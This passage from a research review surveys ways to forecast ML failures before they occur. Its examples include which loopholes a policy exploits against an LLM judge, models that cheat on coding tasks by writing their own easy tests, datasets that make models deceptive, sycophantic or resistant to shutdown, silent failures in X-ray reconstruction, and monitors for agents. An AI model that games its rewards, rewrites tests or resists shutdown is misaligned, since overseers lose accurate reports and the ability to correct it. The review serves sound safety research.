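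Length penalties show the same difficulty. Lamparth and colleagues mention another experiment with a length penalty, using different policies and a different reward model, where the remaining fault was refusing to answer too often. Anyone who had predicted overconfidence from the first experiment would have been wrong about the second.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that such a choice can be predicted under controlled conditions. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge of whether its answers were correct. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The team calculated each worthless pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

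exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of these that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time earns about 5 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns only about 0.7.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were correct for 6 of the 12, and predictions based on the pattern's starting frequency alone were correct for 2. For six further runs, the team chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of these simpler measures led to different predictions. They recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

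They also tested what happens after a repair by blocking one pattern in each of four runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the policy's ordinary answers, so the policy gained little from using it. In runs where they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited another one only 10 to 20 steps later than in the original run.

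Exposure predicts only which flaw comes first. In several runs another pattern later overtook the first, and in every case the judge accepted the new pattern more often. This resembles the example of flaws A and B, where the more common flaw dominates under weak optimisation but the more overrated one overtakes it when optimisation is strong.

The team had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on them, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any. They also worked with 14 patterns that researchers already knew. The results therefore show how a policy selects among known flaws that it already produces fairly often, but they don't help find unknown ones.

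The timing of exploitation is partly predictable too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied models that learned to write code and could cheat, for instance by writing their own easy tests. It fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model and used it to predict when a larger model would cheat in at least half of its answers. For eight new training plans, the simulator's typical error was 11%, versus 24% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same plan.

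In these experiments, a model that cheated more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate also affected the timing. Problem orders the team selected with the simulator delayed the point by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. But the simulator had learned from runs in which models were already exploiting the same loopholes, so it cannot predict the timing for a loophole that no earlier run has exposed.

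## Testing a forecast before the failures are seen

Lyu, Zhao and Qin wrote down which loophole a policy would exploit before they trained it, so they could not fit the forecast to the results. They also compared their measure with two simpler ones. Without such a comparison, researchers can credit a complicated theory for a prediction that a much simpler one makes equally well.

### What a fair test needs

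A fair test needs forecasts fixed beforehand, a set of possible errors chosen without regard to the results, a measured failure rate for each error, and simple predictors to compare the forecasts with. For example, someone forecasting how far behind the glass a depth network will place various mirrors should record a number for each scene and state which results would count against the forecast. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), which studies how further training can damage a reasoning model, registered 70 predictions with numerical thresholds. It registered another 17 during revision, and 7 of those failed. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) predicted that a monitor for AI agents would miss at most 10% of failures in the game Kangaroo. The monitor missed 12%, which might have been counted as a success if no threshold had been set.

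The choice of scenes affects the result as much as the forecast does. If half the scenes are mirrors and half are matte walls, a high correlation between predicted and actual errors may show only that mirrors are harder than walls. Testing the predicted size of the errors requires comparing mirrors with each other.

Estimating a failure rate reliably takes enough trials. If an error occurs half the time, about a third of ten-trial tests will give a rate of 30% or lower, or 70% or higher.

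A rival predictor should be simple, but it must be defined independently of the failures. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested ways to forecast which language model training runs would fail. An alarm based on KL divergence caught 51% of the failures, but KL divergence was also used to label 38 of the 100 failures. Excluding that alarm, the best method caught 41%.

### Silent failures in an X-ray scan

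Gianni's simulated scanner sends no rays through a disc inside the object, but the system still has to estimate the disc's average density. It reports a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. It also runs nine internal checks, such as how well its reconstruction fits the measured rays. A failure is silent when the interval excludes the true value and the combined checks raise no alarm.

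Gianni first calculated the risk for a simple system in which the objects and the noise both follow Gaussian distributions that the system knows exactly. For a given change to the object, averaged over all objects,

risk of silent failure = P(no alarm) × [Φ(−1.96 − e/s) + Φ(−1.96 + e/s)]

Here e is the error that the change adds to the estimate, s is the reported spread, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the interval does not contain the true value (non-coverage).

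Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. The alarm depends only on the measurements, and in this Gaussian system the remaining error in the estimate is independent of the measurements because the estimate already uses all the relevant information in them.

The checks are designed to raise an alarm 5% of the time when the object is unchanged, and they do so at the same rate when it changes in the null space. The table compares such a change with one that raises an alarm 90% of the time.

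| Added error, as a multiple of the spread | Interval misses the truth | Silent failure, invisible change | Silent failure, visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 49% | 5% |
| 3 | 85% | 81% | 9% |

The risk from an invisible change therefore depends only on how much it alters the disc's average. The formula does not hold for an individual object, because the system pulls its estimate towards what is typical, which adds a separate error.

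### From the formula to a forecast

A learned system breaks the formula's assumptions. The prior in Gianni's study is a network, trained on 1,442 slices from real scans, that turns 32 numbers into an image. The relationship between the numbers and the image is curved, but it is nearly straight close to any one setting of the numbers. Gianni applied an adapted version of the formula at 100 random settings and averaged the results. Calculating the score requires the network, the scanner's geometry, the noise level and the checks, but no test scans. To simplify the treatment of alarms, the calculation includes only the check on the overall fit.

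The 240 changes consisted of 192 small discs and 48 patches of unfamiliar material taken from scans of objects such as figs, nuts and screws. The small discs came in two sizes and four strengths, and one of the strengths was a void. Gianni divided the changes equally among four areas: the hidden disc, its immediate surroundings, a comparison disc that the rays could reach, and the rest of the object. He inserted each change into five test slices, with two samples of noise per slice, which gave ten trials per change.

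Two inference methods used the same learned prior. The main one searches for the 32 numbers that best fit the measurements and calculates the spread from how quickly the fit worsens around them. The second moves 200 candidate solutions towards the measurements and uses the differences between them as the spread. Before correction, their 95% intervals for the hidden disc contained the truth for only 69% and 72% of ordinary slices. Gianni more than doubled the width of the intervals to raise coverage to 95%.

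The wider intervals did not prevent silent failures. The main method silently missed 53% of the small discs inserted in the hidden region. These failures became more common with the strength of the change, as the score predicted:

| Change in density | Average score | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 (void) | 0.09 | 20% |
| +0.3 | 0.22 | 35% |
| +0.8 | 0.71 | 71% |
| +1.5 | 0.95 | 87% |

### Simpler predictors did as well

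Gianni fixed only one competing score in advance. It replaced the learned prior with a Gaussian prior based on the mean and pixel covariance of the training images. Its rank correlations with the rate of silent failure were 0.45 for the main method and 0.50 for the second, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for the learned score. This comparison alone would have suggested that the learned prior was essential to the forecast.

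Gianni then tried simpler predictors. One used only the region of the change, and another used only the change's effect on the disc's average. A physics-based score combined the scanner's geometry, the noise and the effect on the average with a single fixed spread. The table gives the rank correlations for the original test and for a later test, described below, in which the rays reached the whole object but were noisy.

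| Predictor | Hidden disc, main method | Hidden disc, second method | Noisy rays, main method | Noisy rays, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Effect on the average | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian prior | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Physics-based score | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Learned score | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

He also repeated the hidden-disc test with 20 slices and then with the disc in another place. Across all three versions, the region alone gave correlations of 0.52 to 0.66, all above his threshold of 0.5. The learned score was always within 0.04 of the physics-based one. Adding the learned score to a statistical model that already included the physics-based score did not detectably improve predictions of individual trials.

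The physics-based score depends partly on the learned network, which supplies its fixed spread and an estimate of the network's usual errors. Without these, the score's correlation was 0.14 to 0.19 lower in five of six comparisons, though each difference could be chance. Gianni concludes that the measurements and the quantity of interest mostly determine which errors are silent. He thinks the learned prior mainly affects how often silent failures occur on ordinary images, because it makes the system overconfident.

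The noisy version included every ray, but the noise grew with the length of a ray's path through the object. Gianni calls this attenuated access. At the weakest of three levels, the longest paths had about 180 times the usual noise. The learned score ranked the errors better than the physics-based score at that level, clearly for the second method and less certainly for the main method. But the simple Gaussian prior did at least as well as the learned prior. At the middle level, which Gianni had planned in advance, the learned score reached only 0.47 for the main method and missed the threshold.

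The correlations are also less secure than one would expect from 240 changes. With 20 slices instead of five, they fell to 0.60 and 0.70. After an adjustment for region and effect size, the learned score's correlation in the original test depended almost entirely on one of the five slices. The objects were real, but Gianni simulated the measurements, and the training and test slices came from the same sample tubes. He recorded the hash in his own project log rather than in an outside registry.

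The score also can't be read as a probability, because on average it was 8 to 9 percentage points below the real rate of silent failure in the original test and up to 13 points above it under the strongest attenuation. It could help someone decide which possible errors to inspect first, but not estimate how often a scanner will miss a defect. That estimate would also require knowing which defects occur in practice, and Gianni's test doesn't show this because he deliberately placed a quarter of his changes in the hidden disc.

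### Forecasting a robot's failures

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) forecast how changes in the surroundings would affect a robot arm that picks up objects. They tested two control programs that each succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions. The 12 changes included coloured lighting, a laptop on the table, a person standing nearby and a different table height.

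For each change, an image generator edited 100 ordinary camera images to show it. A detector measured how far each edited image was from the training images, using the control program's internal features. The team set the detector to flag about 35% of normal images, to match the normal failure rate. The forecast success rate was the share of edited images that the detector did not flag, so if it flagged 90 of the 100, the forecast was 10%.

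More than 500 trials on the real robot gave rank correlations of 0.8 for one program and 0.7 for the other. The forecast success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. Some of that gap is measurement error, because a success rate measured over 20 attempts is uncertain by about 10 points. The detector correctly ranked a change in table height as much more harmful than a person nearby.

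The main results do not compare the method with a simple baseline, such as ranking the changes by how many pixels they alter. The team also used different detector settings for the two programs, and reports that settings like those it chose for the second program improve that program's forecasts. This makes it hard to tell how well the method would do with settings fixed before the trials.

Majumdar and colleagues then trained one program further on data from the three changes with the worst forecasts. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold under those changes and two- to fivefold under other lights and backgrounds for which they had collected no data, so any extra variety might have helped as much. Training another copy on data from changes with good forecasts would show whether choosing the changes by their forecasts mattered.

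This method detects unfamiliar images, so it is suited to finding gaps in the training data. It would probably miss an error the network learned from the training signal. If a depth network's training videos contain many mirrors, a new mirror will look familiar, and the detector will not flag it.

### Forecasting from the training data

Training a language model further on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither leading language models nor human annotators could effectively predict such effects from the examples. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues built a larger test with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The task is to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase one kind of failure, as measured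 by 200 multiple-choice questions.

In their forecaster, an AI agent reads the dataset and describes any harmful patterns. A second model rates how strongly these patterns push towards each failure. A simple formula, fitted to earlier training results, combines the ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model being trained already showed it. The final test used other datasets and the five most capable models, none of which were in those earlier results.

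The team measured success by AUROC, the chance that a case where the failure increased gets a higher forecast than a case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The forecaster scored 0.80, but a baseline that used only how common each failure usually is scored 0.71. The baseline also beat all 17 leading language models that the team asked directly for forecasts, the best of which scored 0.65.

This simple baseline gives the same forecast for every dataset, so it cannot compare them. Within a single kind of failure, it scored exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster scored 0.79. Reading the data therefore added information, unlike the learned prior in the hidden-disc test. But it did not help predict which failures a given dataset would cause, because two simple statistics alone did as well as the full forecaster on that task. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect training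 examples, which often reduced bad answers to the multiple-choice questions but had no clear benefit in long test conversations.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways readers would not expect. One dataset of ordinary questions and answers made a model apologise repeatedly when criticised. The team then showed machine-learning researchers 64 of the datasets and asked them to pick which of eight behaviours each one caused.

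In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset did cause. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86%. Guessing would give 50%, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. But 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist being shut down, so always choosing that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage is real. The search had favoured datasets with surprising effects, so these scores don't show how predictable the effects of ordinary training data are.

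Other forecasts start from a model that already exists. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates what each task demands and compares this with a model's abilities. In tests with 15 language models and 63 tasks, this approach predicted success on new questions better than methods trained directly on the text, especially for new kinds of task. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) forecasts errors on idioms and other figurative language before a model writes an answer, using the probability the model assigns to the words of the input.

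Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and have a new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, this method was right 92% of the time about whether errors would become more or less common. A fair baseline is to always predict the more common direction, which would do almost as well if, for example, 90% of the error rates fell. Because the researchers observe the new model's failures directly, the method forecasts how often those failures will occur after release, not which failures training will produce.

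### Alarms during use

Some systems raise an alarm while a model or robot is working. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish between recognising a failed answer once it is complete, noticing a failure under way and warning before it begins. They tested alarms on three language models that get stuck repeating themselves. Alarms trained on the models' internal activity often warned in time for two of them, but none of the six untrained methods did much better than random alarms.

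Trained alarms learn from failures people have already seen. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a limit on false alarms for robots. On new tasks, their alarm stayed within the limit in 40% to 86% of test runs where they had certified it, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods.

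In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) included two useful controls. They cut all attempts at the same task to the same length, because an attempt's length could otherwise reveal whether it had failed. They also compared their alarm with a simple formula based on seven summary statistics of the same internal data. The formula scored 78 and the full alarm scored 85, on a scale where guessing scores 50, so very simple measurements capture most of what the alarm detects.

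### Finding groups of failures afterwards

A more common approach is to test the finished system and look for patterns in its errors. *HiBug2* (2025) calls this error slice discovery and describes two ways to do it. Some methods group similar failures and then describe what those failures have in common. Others label images with attributes, such as "night" or "wet road", and then look for attributes that occur with many errors. For networks that locate or outline objects, *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a program to propose patterns and then checks them statistically.

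To test such methods, researchers need to know which blind spots a model actually has. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained networks on artificial images to have known blind spots, then checked which methods found them.

These searches can find failures that nobody would have thought to forecast, but they miss any error that also appears in the test labels, such as a wrong distance for glass. Searching through many groups also produces false discoveries. Suppose a network is wrong on a random 10% of images. Among 1,000 separate groups of 20 images, about 43 will have an error rate of 25% or more by chance.

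A group found this way can become a forecast if someone writes down its description and then tests the network on new images that match it. New cases can also separate rival explanations, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues with an example from machine translation. A pattern inside a translation model might represent a person's gender or just their profession, and only unfamiliar examples can show which. If a search finds that a depth network does badly in bathrooms, the cause could be the mirrors or the plain white tiles. Testing the network on photographs of tiled bathrooms without mirrors, and of mirrors in other rooms, would distinguish the two.
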